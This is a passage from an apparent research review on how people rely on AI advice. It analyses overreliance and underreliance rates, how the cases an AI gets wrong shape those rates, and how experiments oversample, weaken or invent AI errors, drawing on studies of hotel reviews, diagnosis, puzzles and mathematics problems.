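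This calculation is rough because it treats ten very different tasks as one. It may also exaggerate people's reluctance to switch to the AI's answer. In four of the datasets nobody gave a first answer, so Berger and colleagues estimated switching by comparing people who had advice with people who had none. Where everyone without advice already agreed with the AI, there was no switching to measure, but the researchers entered an acceptance rate of zero.

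Another of their results, which doesn't depend on the model, shows that a method can be more accurate overall but have a higher overreliance rate. They simulated a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and, if their answers differ, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This procedure was about 10 points more accurate than people who received advice when the AI was right, and 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. Overall it was 4.45 points more accurate, because the AI was usually right. Someone who compared only overreliance rates would have chosen to give people advice, which was the less accurate method.

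The results for individual tasks also suggest that people adjust poorly to the AI's relative accuracy. When telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so people would have gained simply by accepting more advice. When judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people's response bias was close to neutral, which is roughly optimal under the model. Within datasets, people who did poorly without advice had more to gain from it, but Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between them and better performers in how readily they accepted it.

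### Changing only what people know about the AI

The threshold can respond to the AI's accuracy only if people have some idea how accurate it is. The simplest test is to give everyone the same advice but vary what they are told about its accuracy. The cases and the AI's errors then stay the same, so any difference in the rates must come from people's behaviour.

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) did this with hotel reviews, varying the accuracy claimed for a machine that was in fact right 87% of the time. Claiming a lower accuracy generally reduced both people's trust in the machine's predictions and their own accuracy. This is the direction the model predicts, since people lost accuracy by trusting a good machine less.

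However, even a claimed accuracy of 50%, which is no better than chance on a two-option task, produced more trust than no claim. Participants may not have understood what 50% meant, since the effect almost disappeared when the experimenters explained the accuracy as a frequency.

Telling people an AI's accuracy may also change their beliefs without changing their decisions. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI advised people on whether the answer was "over 21" or "under 21", and some participants were told its accuracy rates. This information raised their belief in the correctness of "over 21" recommendations by 5.8 percentage points. "Under 21" recommendations were right 80% of the time, but people who were told the rates believed on average that they were right 62% of the time, compared with 58% for people who weren't told. The information made no meaningful overall difference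 to how people updated their answers. Even the informed group underestimated the AI's reliability, so a threshold that looks too strict given the AI's real accuracy may have been reasonable given what they believed.

People may not notice differences in AI quality. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) used lie-detection AIs of low, medium and high quality. Whichever AI they had, the typical participant expected it to be right on 3 of 5 transcripts. Participants who expected more from the AI were more likely to switch to its answer, as the model predicts, but their expectations didn't follow the AI's actual quality. If a study like this found different overreliance rates for the three AIs, differences in which cases the AIs got wrong would be a more likely explanation than changes in people's thresholds.

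### Changing the AI

Experiments that change the AI's accuracy let people learn from its record, but they usually also change which cases it gets wrong. Raising accuracy from 70% to 90% on the same 100 cases turns 20 wrong answers into right ones, so the overreliance rate at 90% is based on only 10 of the 30 cases used at 70%. Researchers could compare people on the 10 cases that the AI gets wrong at both accuracy levels, but few of these experiments allow that comparison.

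Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, avoided the problem with an artificial task. They asked 60 students to imagine a factory whose defective products tended to be longer than intact ones. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle representing a product and a red or green square showing a classification system's verdict, then decided whether to reject the product. The student then learned whether the decision was correct. Each student completed 100 trials with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 with one that was right 87% of the time. The first 50 trials with each system were practice.

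For half of the students, the lengths of intact and defective products overlapped so much that even the best judgment by eye would be right only about 69% of the time. For the other half, it would be right about 87% of the time. The rectangles came from the same distributions whichever system the students used, and the system classified each item independently of the student, so its errors fell on both easy and hard cases.

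A student who ignored the system would use one cutoff and reject every product longer than that. A student who used it well would set a lower cutoff after a red verdict than after a green one, and the gap between the two cutoffs should be larger when the system is better. Douer and Meyer measured this gap in standard deviations. The last two columns below show overreliance rates calculated from their averages, assuming the two cutoffs were equally far from the midpoint.

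| Accuracy by eye | System accuracy | Best gap | Actual gap | Overreliance rate at best gap | Overreliance rate at actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 1.6 | 1.2 | 62% | 54% |
| 69% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.0 | 93% | 69% |
| 87% | 69% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 21% | 21% |
| 87% | 87% | 1.7 | 1.1 | 38% | 27% |

Students moved their cutoffs in the right direction when the system improved, but not far enough. Weak students with the better system fell furthest short. They accepted about 69% of its wrong verdicts, which most studies would describe as serious overreliance, yet they relied on it too little, because they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the system.

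The students knew that the systems differed, rating the better one's ability at 5.4 on average and the weaker one's at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Douer and Meyer conclude that the weak students overestimated their own ability relative to the system's. The experiment gives good evidence that people adjust too little even with constant feedback and comparable cases. However, students judging rectangles may differ from professionals judging cases they know well.

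In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Cao and Huang (2022) varied both the AI's accuracy and the task's difficulty, and tracked participants' eye movements. Participants looked at a picture of a structure of 15 coloured cubes and filled in a 4-by-4 grid to show how it would look from above or below. In practice rounds without AI, they got 99% of the squares right for the view from above and 49% for the view from below. In the main task, the AI's suggestion appeared once they had filled in four squares. One group's AI made no errors, another's made one small error in 4 of its 10 suggestions, and a third's made large errors in all 10. The analysis covered 35 people.

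The final grids matched the AI's suggestions on 98%, 90% and 55% of squares respectively. Most of this fall comes from the AI's lower accuracy rather than from people relying on it less, since someone who ignored the AI and solved every puzzle perfectly would have matched it on 100%, 97.5% and 49% of squares. Overreliance and underreliance rates for whole suggestions could not have shown how reliance changed either, because the perfect AI gave no wrong suggestions, which are needed to compute an overreliance rate, and the worst AI gave no fully right ones, which are needed to compute an underreliance rate.

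The interaction with difficulty is more informative. With the middling AI, people matched 96% of its squares on the easy view but only 83% on the hard one. Since 97.5% of those squares were right, people must have departed from good advice on the task where they most needed it.

The share of time people spent looking at the suggestion did not differ significantly between the three AIs, even though people with the worst one said they relied on it much less. They may still have adjusted their reliance, because people have to look at a suggestion to discover that it is bad. With only 10 to 14 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest difference.

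Two other studies come closer to measuring acceptance of wrong advice. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) scored how far people moved towards a classifier and away from the truth. It compared classifiers with accuracies of 0.03, 0.76 and 0.97, each with several kinds of explanation. Every version of a more accurate classifier ranked above every version of a less accurate one. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people's answers deviated on average by 39.5 points from a low-accuracy AI that was very confident someone was lying, and by 26.4 points from a high-accuracy one. Neither study separates greater willingness to follow a more accurate AI from differences in the cases each AI got wrong.

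### Older research on automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines such as alarms and autopilots, have long varied the reliability of automated aids. Schoeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which people quickly overrelied on good automation and underrelied on poor automation. The ideal person in the table for the four AIs shows the same pattern, with an overreliance rate that doubles and an underreliance rate that falls almost to zero as accuracy rises from 60% to 90%. To show that people rely on automation wrongly, a study would therefore have to show that they adjust their reliance by more or less than they should.

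Some evidence suggests that people adjust their reliance too little to the AI's accuracy. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites findings that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because they expect it to be flawless and react strongly when it fails. It also cites findings that aids less than roughly 70% to 75% reliable can make performance worse than having no aid. A person who knew how poor the aid was could avoid this harm by ignoring it. People seem to use good aids too little and bad ones too much, although saving effort for other tasks may be worth some loss of accuracy.

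Higher reliability doesn't always bring more acceptance of wrong advice. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people using the more reliable aid accepted more of its right advice and decided faster, but rejected wrong advice as often as people using the less reliable one. The paper notes that this differs from earlier findings. A lower threshold would have increased acceptance of both kinds of advice, so in the model's terms the difference comes partly from better discrimination between right and wrong advice. The study may also have missed a small change, because a more reliable aid makes fewer errors and so leaves less evidence about how people respond to them.

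### When errors are rare

People may also stop looking for errors when a system is very reliable. Douer and Meyer describe operators who turn to other tasks while an alarm system is silent, trusting it to alert them to problems. Attention can also lapse during a long, uneventful watch, which psychologists call a loss of vigilance. If this happens, people become worse at telling right output from wrong, and d' falls.

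However, people can miss more errors without any lapse of attention. Consider someone who checks statements written by an AI, with a d' of 2 for telling false statements from true ones. Suppose that missing an error is as bad as wrongly changing a true statement. The threshold rule in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* then gives these results:

| Share of statements that are wrong | Errors caught | True statements wrongly changed |
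|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 46% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 0.05% |

The checker misses 90% of errors in the last row but is as attentive and skilled as in the first row. When almost everything is true, a statement that looks somewhat doubtful is still probably true. If missing an error were 99 times as bad as changing a true statement, the checker in the last row should go back to catching 84% of errors, which would mean wrongly changing 16% of the true statements.

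Researchers can tell a loss of vigilance from a change of threshold only if they also record what people do with correct output. A checker catches fewer errors in both cases, but one who has become more lenient also leaves more true statements alone, while one whose attention has lapsed shows less of this improvement. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors, because a test scored only on errors caught favours people who are suspicious of everything.

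The two causes are hard to separate in practice because d' depends partly on effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. When the AI makes one error in 100 recommendations, most checks have no benefit. A person may reasonably check less, become worse at spotting errors as a result, and then have even more reason to accept the AI's recommendations.

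## Why does it matter which cases the AI gets wrong?

Two AIs can both be right 80% of the time while one fails on cases people also find hard and the other fails on cases people rarely get wrong. People would then have very different overreliance rates with the two AIs, even if they treated both AIs' advice the same way.

### Moving the errors

This example has 100 cases, 50 easy and 50 hard, each with two possible answers. People working alone are right on 95% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones. The AI gets 20 of the 100 wrong. People who disagree with the AI switch to its answer 20% of the time when it is wrong (f_w = 0.2) and 30% of the time when it is right (f_c = 0.3). The rows below differ only in which 20 cases the AI gets wrong.

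| AI's errors | h_w | h_c | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on easy cases | 0.95 | 0.70 | 24% | 21% | 78.4% |
| Spread evenly | 0.75 | 0.75 | 40% | 17.5% | 78.0% |
| All on hard cases | 0.55 | 0.80 | 56% | 14% | 77.6% |

The rates follow from the two formulas given earlier. When all the AI's errors are on hard cases, people's initial answers are wrong on 45% of the AI-error trials, and the AI confirms their mistake. They also abandon a fifth of their correct answers on these trials, which adds another 11 points to overreliance. Underreliance falls because fewer of the cases with correct advice are hard.

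Overreliance more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row, while final accuracy changes by less than one point. Moving the errors to harder cases raises overreliance and lowers underreliance. This is easy to mistake for a greater willingness to defer, which has the same effects. Lower skill, by contrast, raises both rates.

RAIR is 30% and RSR is 80% in every row, but only because the example holds the switch rates fixed. In practice, people probably give up a right answer more readily on a hard case. Suppose they do so in 10% of disagreements on easy cases and 30% on hard ones. If all the AI's errors are on easy cases, RSR is then 90% and the overreliance rate is 14.5%. If they are all on hard cases, RSR is 70% and the overreliance rate is 61.5%.

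People may also learn where the AI fails. Suppose that someone can tell easy cases from hard ones, and for each kind decides whether to use their own answer or the AI's. The best choices are:

| AI's errors | Easy cases | Hard cases | Final accuracy | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on easy cases | own answer | AI's answer | 97.5% | 5% |
| Spread evenly | own answer | AI's answer | 87.5% | 52.5% |
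| All on hard cases | AI's answer | AI's answer | 80% | 100% |

An AI that fails on easy cases is by far the most useful here, because people can correct its errors. If the AI fails only on hard cases, this person can do no better than copy it, and so accepts every error it makes.

### Do people and AIs miss the same cases?

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, real AI errors were more common on cases that people also got wrong. The AI was right in 77% of all cases. People disagreed with a right AI in 21% of all cases and with a wrong AI in 13%. They were therefore right on about 73% of the cases that the AI got right (56 of 77), but only about 57% of those it got wrong (13 of 23).

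This overlap noticeably raises the overreliance rate. The switch rates reported earlier (20% when the AI was wrong and 34% when it was right) imply an overreliance rate of about 54% and an underreliance rate of about 18%. If people had been as accurate on the cases the AI got wrong as on those it got right, the same switch rates would have given an overreliance rate of about 42%.

In the procedure where a second person settles disagreements without seeing the AI's answer, that person backed the right answer in 71% of cases when the AI was right, but in only 47% when it was wrong. Deference can't explain the 47%, because the second person had no advice to defer to. Berger and colleagues conclude that people's independent choices resemble the AI's when the AI is wrong.

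However, the 47% is hard to interpret. When the first person disagreed with a wrong AI answer, that person was right, which suggests that the case was one of the easier ones, so a second person from the same group should be right more often than the 57% average. The figure is probably lower because Berger and colleagues calculated the rates case by case, which gave equal weight to a case where one person in ten contradicted the AI and a case where nine in ten did.

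Another of their results suggests a figure nearer 70%. When the AI was wrong, the procedure with a second person was 17 points less accurate than people working alone. That loss comes from cases where the first person was right and the second was wrong. These were roughly 17 of every 57 cases with a right first answer, so the second person was right in about 70% of those 57. The gap between 57% and 73% is therefore better evidence of shared difficulty than the gap between 47% and 71%.

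Scoring decisions may also have created some of the overlap. In the two datasets on bowel lesions, physicians and the AI could both give an indefinite answer, which counted as wrong. In a dataset on news headlines, ChatGPT 3.5 gave no definite verdict on 65% of the true headlines. These answers also counted as errors, although they gave people no wrong verdict to accept.

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, found a larger gap. The study used 160 questions, each giving the beginning and end of a short story and two explanations of what happened in between. Each of the 120 participants answered 40 questions. They chose the better explanation 82.5% of the time when the AI model DeepSeek-R1 was right and 47.8% when it was wrong. The averages imply that the model got only about 17 questions wrong, but the pattern held across eight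 models. On questions that at least three-quarters of those models failed, people were right 48.7% of the time.

Difficulty alone can't easily push people's accuracy below 50% on a question with two answers. Some of the questions may be misleading, or the official answer may be debatable. If the answer is debatable, careful people and good models would both be marked wrong for a reasonable choice, and the question would seem to be hard for both.

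Chen and colleagues' experiment on tutors' praise, described earlier, allows the same kind of comparison because participants judged one batch of remarks without AI. The last column below is the share of the AI's errors that people also made.

| Task | People right where AI was right | People right where AI was wrong | Overreliance rate if people ignored the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets on diagnosis, misinformation and other subjects | 73% | 57% | 43% |
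| Explaining stories | 82.5% | 48% | 52% |
| Judging praise, professional tutors | 75% | 48% | 52% |
| Judging praise, online group | 78% | 46% | 54% |

In all four rows, people do worse on the cases the AI gets wrong than on the cases it gets right, so the even spread in the first example would be a poor assumption for these tasks.

Other studies measure the overlap with correlations, and they disagree about its size. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains why simply counting how often two judges agree is misleading. Two judges with accuracies m and p whose errors are independent will still both be right, or both be wrong, at this rate:

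expected agreement = m × p + (1 − m) × (1 − p)

If both are 95% accurate, this comes to 90.5%. A useful measure has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

This measure is zero when the errors are independent. The paper also correlates each model's success on individual items with the share of people who got each item right. The correlation was 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.53 for SigLIP, a vision model that was more accurate than the people. The overlap therefore depends on the AI as well as the task.

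*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested people and four AI models on spotting synthetic images in legal evidence. People's successes correlated weakly with those of any one model (0.26 to 0.34), while the models' successes correlated strongly with each other (0.66 to 0.84). Part of this difference may be noise, because an image needed only one definite human verdict to enter the comparison, and one person's lucky guess or slip weakens a correlation. In mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of about −0.52 between how hard people rated problems and how often AI models solved them, so the models tended to do worse on problems people found harder, with many exceptions.

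Some AI errors are unrelated to how difficult people find a task. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 mathematics problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people recruited online, but its success on a problem was unrelated to how many people had solved it.

Newer models still fail on things that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The remaining errors of the 18 models were mostly in visual perception, where people did best:

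| | Mathematics and symbols | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 84% |
| Models | 98% | 83% |

The percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64). People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Even in the final test, the models did no better on questions that all four human testers solved (89%) than on those that only three solved (93%).

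This test can't show how common such failures are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several models had failed. That rule may also have produced some of the negative correlation. To make a model fail in categories where models are strong, the writers may have needed trickier questions, which people would find harder too.

Researchers therefore can't assume they know whether an AI's errors fall on cases that are hard for people, and the answer could differ between tasks in the same study. A current model's mistakes in counting objects may lead to a low overreliance rate because people can see the right answer for themselves, while its mistakes in interpreting stories may lead to a high one.

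### Noticing an error

Which cases the AI gets wrong could also change how people treat its advice, by changing how good they think the AI is. This depends on people noticing the errors, which they do more often on easy cases.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) varied which sentences had wrong labels while keeping the labels' overall accuracy the same. Participants read 30 sentences from descriptions of products people wanted to buy. Each sentence had a label saying that it described a jacket or a laptop, and participants judged whether the label was right. An earlier group had sorted the sentences without labels. Everyone got the easy third right, about 70% to 80% got the difficult third right, and about 40% to 60% got the impossible third right. Each of the three groups of 45 participants saw eight wrong labels, which were all on easy sentences for one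 group, difficult sentences for another and impossible sentences for the third, so the labels were 73% accurate for every group.

Participants accepted 21% of the labels on easy sentences when the errors fell there, compared with 58% on difficult sentences and 67% on impossible ones when the errors fell on those. Each of these figures covers eight wrong labels and two right ones. If people accepted the two right labels as often as other groups accepted right labels on similar sentences, the results imply these rates:

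| Errors on | Overreliance rate if people ignored the labels | Estimated overreliance rate | Estimated underreliance rate | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sentences | 0% | 1% | 13% | 66% |
| Difficult sentences | about 25% | 50% | 11% | 73% |
| Impossible sentences | about 50% | 64% | 7% | 78% |

The two rates move in opposite directions, as in the worked example. But the overreliance rate rises more than people's unaided mistakes can explain. The estimates imply that people gave up almost no right answers on easy sentences and about three in ten on the others. Some participants wrote that they accepted the label whenever they were unsure.

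Perceived accuracy was lowest when the errors were on easy sentences. Participants noticed more of these errors, which is enough to explain the difference without assuming that they judged each one more harshly. They estimated that 34% of all labels were wrong, close to the 36% they had rejected. Participants who saw errors on impossible sentences rejected only 14% of labels but estimated that 22% were wrong, perhaps because they doubted some of the labels they had accepted.

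### Judging an error once people know about it

Dreyfuss and Raux used the mathematics problems to test whether people also draw stronger conclusions from an error on an easy problem. Participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve one problem, learned whether it had solved another, and then revised their prediction.

People expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that are hard for humans, although its success was unrelated to human difficulty. Difficulty affected these predictions about half as much as it affected predictions of another person's performance. People also lowered their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. That was a mistake for this AI, though it makes sense for a human test-taker, since someone who can't do simple sums will probably fail at algebra.

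A second experiment gave people time to learn the pattern. Participants chose 60 times whether a human or an AI would attempt a problem, and saw the result after each choice. Humans were better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI was far better on the hard ones (66% against 23%). The best policy was to use humans for easy problems and the AI for hard ones, as in the first two rows of the policy table above.

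When the AI had a name and a chatty interface, 55% of participants ended up with the best policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", the figures were 73% and 15%. Many people can therefore learn where an AI fails if the pattern is simple and feedback is immediate, but this is harder when the AI seems human.

Dreyfuss and Raux found a related effect outside the laboratory with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real answers that were all useless but varied in how reasonable they were. For example, if the question is about car seats, an answer about where to install one is more reasonable than an answer about baby food. After seeing the less reasonable errors, 39% of participants chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% after the more reasonable ones.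 Later use was also lower, at 1.3% compared with 3.3%, but this is a difference of only about nine people.

Earlier human-factors experiments on target detection linked an automated aid's failures on easy trials to a loss of trust. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) therefore expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people from using the AI more than errors on hard tasks would, but they found no clear difference in what people would pay to use it.

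Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of three boxes to branching ones with seven. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 each time it succeeded. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought this chance was worth.

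| | Mean bid |
|---|---|
| 10% of attempts failed | $0.27 |
| 30% failed | $0.24 |
| 50% failed | $0.21 |
| Failures on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Failures on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

More failures led to lower bids, but the difference between easy and hard failures was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). This is only weak evidence that it doesn't matter which cases the AI gets wrong. The estimate is uncertain enough that easy failures could have lowered bids by 3 or 4 cents, which is more than adding two failures did.

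People also responded weakly to the number of failures. For a participant who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, the chance to use it was worth 45 cents at a 10% failure rate and 25 cents at 50%, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may also have been thinking about their own ability. Whatever the reason, bids changed so little with accuracy that an effect of placement would be hard to detect.

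The average bid can also hide a sensible reaction to the tool's errors. Participants bid on a mixture of easy, medium and hard diagrams. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on easy diagrams could bid less on those and more on hard ones, leaving their average unchanged.

Anthis and colleagues suggest other reasons for the result. Both patterns of failure were easy to spot, so people may have felt equally able to predict the tool. Bids may also not reflect every change in belief. On a questionnaire, participants' expectations of how useful AI would be differed significantly between easy and hard failures (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. They may have had weaker expectations of what AI can do, and so may have relied more on what they had just seen.

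These findings are compatible if easy errors lower people's opinion of an AI but have a smaller effect on whether they use it. None of these four experiments with known failures measured how often people later accepted right and wrong advice, so they don't show how much the placement of errors changes the switch rates through trust. Starting accuracy changes the overreliance rate independently of trust, and would do so even if people never learned that the AI had made a mistake.

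### Errors concentrated in one answer

An AI's errors can also cluster in one kind of answer. This often happens when its training data contain many more examples of one class than of others (class imbalance), so the AI gives the common answer too often.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* compared two AIs that helped 46 people decide whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. Each participant saw 60 cases with each AI, and each AI was right on 30 of its 60. Average RAIR was 55% and RSR was 58% with the balanced AI, compared with 12% and 75% with the unbalanced one.

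People seem to have become more reluctant to take the unbalanced AI's advice, and also worse at telling right advice from wrong. The paper suggests that they noticed the AI's systematic errors and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. A general loss of trust would lower RAIR and raise RSR, but it doesn't explain why people switched to the AI's answer less often when it was right (12%) than when it was wrong and their own answer was right (25%). With the balanced AI, these rates were 55% and 42%.

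The instructions may have contributed to the low RAIR. They described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, but the study's cases came from a pool with equal numbers of the three diseases. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to reject a dengue diagnosis, and the unbalanced AI probably made that diagnosis in many of the cases it got right. The low RAIR may therefore reflect participants' beliefs about dengue more than their attitude to the AI.

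The unbalanced AI's advice doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold, relative to the balanced AI. Over the 60 cases, people also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice. When an AI's errors all favor the same answer, people can start making those errors in their own first answers. A later error of the same kind then matches their first answer, so it raises the overreliance rate but no longer counts towards RSR.

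## What happens when researchers choose or invent the AI's errors?

In many experiments on AI advice, the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong and on which cases. A model that is right 95% of the time makes about one error in a session of 20 cases, so researchers who want to see how people handle errors usually arrange for more. They may select extra cases that the model got wrong, train a worse model, or make up the wrong answers themselves. Others show a real model's output unchanged.

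| Source of the errors | Displayed accuracy | Cases with wrong advice | Wrong answers | Explanations and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sample from a real model | About the same as the model's own | The model's real failures | As plausible as in practice | The model's own |
| Real model, errors oversampled | Set by the researcher | Real failures, perhaps not typical ones | Real, but far more frequent | The model's own |
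| Deliberately weakened model | Set roughly, through training | Many that a good model would get right | Often cruder | The weak model's own |
| Answers flipped or written by the researcher | Set exactly | Wherever the researcher or chance puts them | Anything from absurd to expert | Invented too, or absent |

### Errors from real models

A natural sample is the easiest to interpret, because the AI is wrong as often as it would be in use, and on the same cases. Few studies use a completely natural sample. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* left the answers of a real model, GPT-5-mini, unaltered, but dropped one set of questions from its main comparison because the model got 98.3% of them right. It also gave people AI help only on the questions where the model was least confident. The model was right on 68.9% of all test questions, but on only 37.7% of those where people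 had help. Selecting questions this way can be realistic, since an organisation may send people only the cases its model is unsure of, but the results apply to that arrangement and not to one in which people review everything.

Some errors are too rare to study in a natural sample of ordinary size. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports a Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 per 1,000 were found before the next round. Even if all of those later cancers had been visible at screening and missed, researchers would need about 6,500 ordinary screenings to include ten of them.

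The usual remedy is to oversample the model's errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each. For each puzzle, students chose one of eight panels to complete a pattern. The researchers didn't alter the AI's answers, but chose puzzles so that six answers were right and four wrong. They also chose hard puzzles, including some that most participants in an earlier experiment got wrong, so that people would have a reason to consider the advice. Students without AI got 24.6% right.

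When the AI was wrong, students shown explanations written by a language model rejected its answer and found the right one in 16.2% of cases. Students shown the AI's probabilities for each option did so in 37.5%, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Someone who ignored the AI would have solved only about 25% of these puzzles, if they were as hard as the rest, so the 16.2% is weaker evidence of severe overreliance than it looks. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different models, which may have failed on different puzzles.

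Oversampling errors also distorts how accurate any confidence scores shown with the advice appear. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence in each of 100 answers and 95 of them are right, so its scores are accurate. If researchers show six of the right answers and four of the wrong ones, participants see 95% confidence scores on answers that are right 60% of the time. Cohen and colleagues ran another experiment with six right and four wrong answers from ChatGPT-5 to hard questions from a law school admission test. The model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. If participants learned to distrust those probabilities, that lesson would fit the sample but might not fit the model's answers in general.

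### A model made worse on purpose

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict from a student's record whether the student would graduate or drop out. In a pilot study, people got just under 70% right, while simple models exceeded 95%. The researchers wanted enough errors from both people and the AI to analyse, so in the first round they set the AI's advice by hand, with 11 of 15 answers right. They then built an explanation for each answer by calculating how well each fact about the student fitted it. In the second round they trained a real model but limited its data and training steps to hold it to the same accuracy.

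A weakened model makes real errors, and its explanations accurately describe how it works. But a model with over 95% accuracy would avoid at least four-fifths of the errors made by a model with 73% accuracy. Some of these errors may be easy for people to spot, which would lower the overreliance rate. Participants' final accuracy was 72%, about the same as the weakened AI's, so the study can't show how much accuracy people would lose by overruling the much better models that were available.

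The change of method also makes the study's main comparison harder to interpret. Spillner and colleagues found that text or bar-chart explanations made people more likely to switch to the AI's answer than no explanation did. But the text and bar-chart groups came from the second round and the group without explanations came from the first, so the groups differed in the source of the advice as well as the format of the explanation.

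### Invented errors

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 15 used an actual AI and 7 a simulated one. They describe simulation as well accepted but warn that it may not reproduce how a real AI behaves or how people respond to one.

Researchers simulate AI advice mainly so that they can control it. *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025) tested two ways of displaying information to people choosing between targets. In each set of eight trials, the simulated AI suggested the best target five times, a second-rate one twice and the worst one once. The researchers balanced the order across participants to spread the bad suggestions evenly over the trials. The paper gives the AI's accuracy as 75%, which counts a second-rate suggestion as half right, but only 62.5% of the suggestions were the best available.

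*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) also used a simulated AI, which advised clinicians on emergency treatment for injured patients. Its accuracy was set at 75%, based on earlier experiments. To make the errors look realistic, the researchers assigned them to treatments that a statistical model had rated as borderline. If borderline decisions are also hard for clinicians, this choice raises the overreliance rate.

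In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) chose the AI's errors at random. For each science question or medical case, they drew a confidence level between 50% and 95% and made the AI right with that probability. The AI's confidence was accurate on average but unrelated to the question's difficulty, so the AI could show 90% confidence on a question that would be hard for a real model. The researchers made the wrong answers plausible by offering only the most tempting wrong option for each science question and by having a language model write arguments for both right and wrong answers. They acknowledge that an AI built this way may give contradictory answers to nearly identical problems.

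Inventing the advice lets researchers give some participants right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, which real models rarely allow. A difference in difficulty then can't explain the result. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six fictitious patient cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint on the trial, says the trial aimed to find out whether erroneous advice makes such physicians' diagnoses worse. Physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower. Since the comparison was with good advice rather than no advice, some of the gap may come from the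 help that the other group received.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* put its synthetic errors in the same three of five writing tasks for everyone. People judged the AI's output less accurately on those tasks, but the errors may not be the only reason, since the tasks may have differed in other ways too.

### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues' experiment testing RAIR and RSR shows how oversampling affects a study's conclusions. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a conventional text classifier that was right 86% of the time. In a natural sample of 16 reviews, it would have made about two errors.

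The researchers instead gave each participant 16 reviews. The AI had labelled four fake and four genuine reviews correctly and mislabelled four of each, so its displayed accuracy was 50%. The researchers explain that this let them use a good model, which should give good explanations, while still including enough wrong advice.

Participants first practised on two reviews and learned the right answers. For each of the 16 main reviews, they gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's verdict, and answered again. One group of 100 saw only the verdict. The other group, 99 people after one exclusion, also saw the words that had influenced the AI, highlighted by importance. Nobody learned how accurate the AI was or received feedback on the main reviews. Each correct answer earned 12 cents.

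| | Verdict only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Starting accuracy | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final accuracy | 53.9% | 56.3% |

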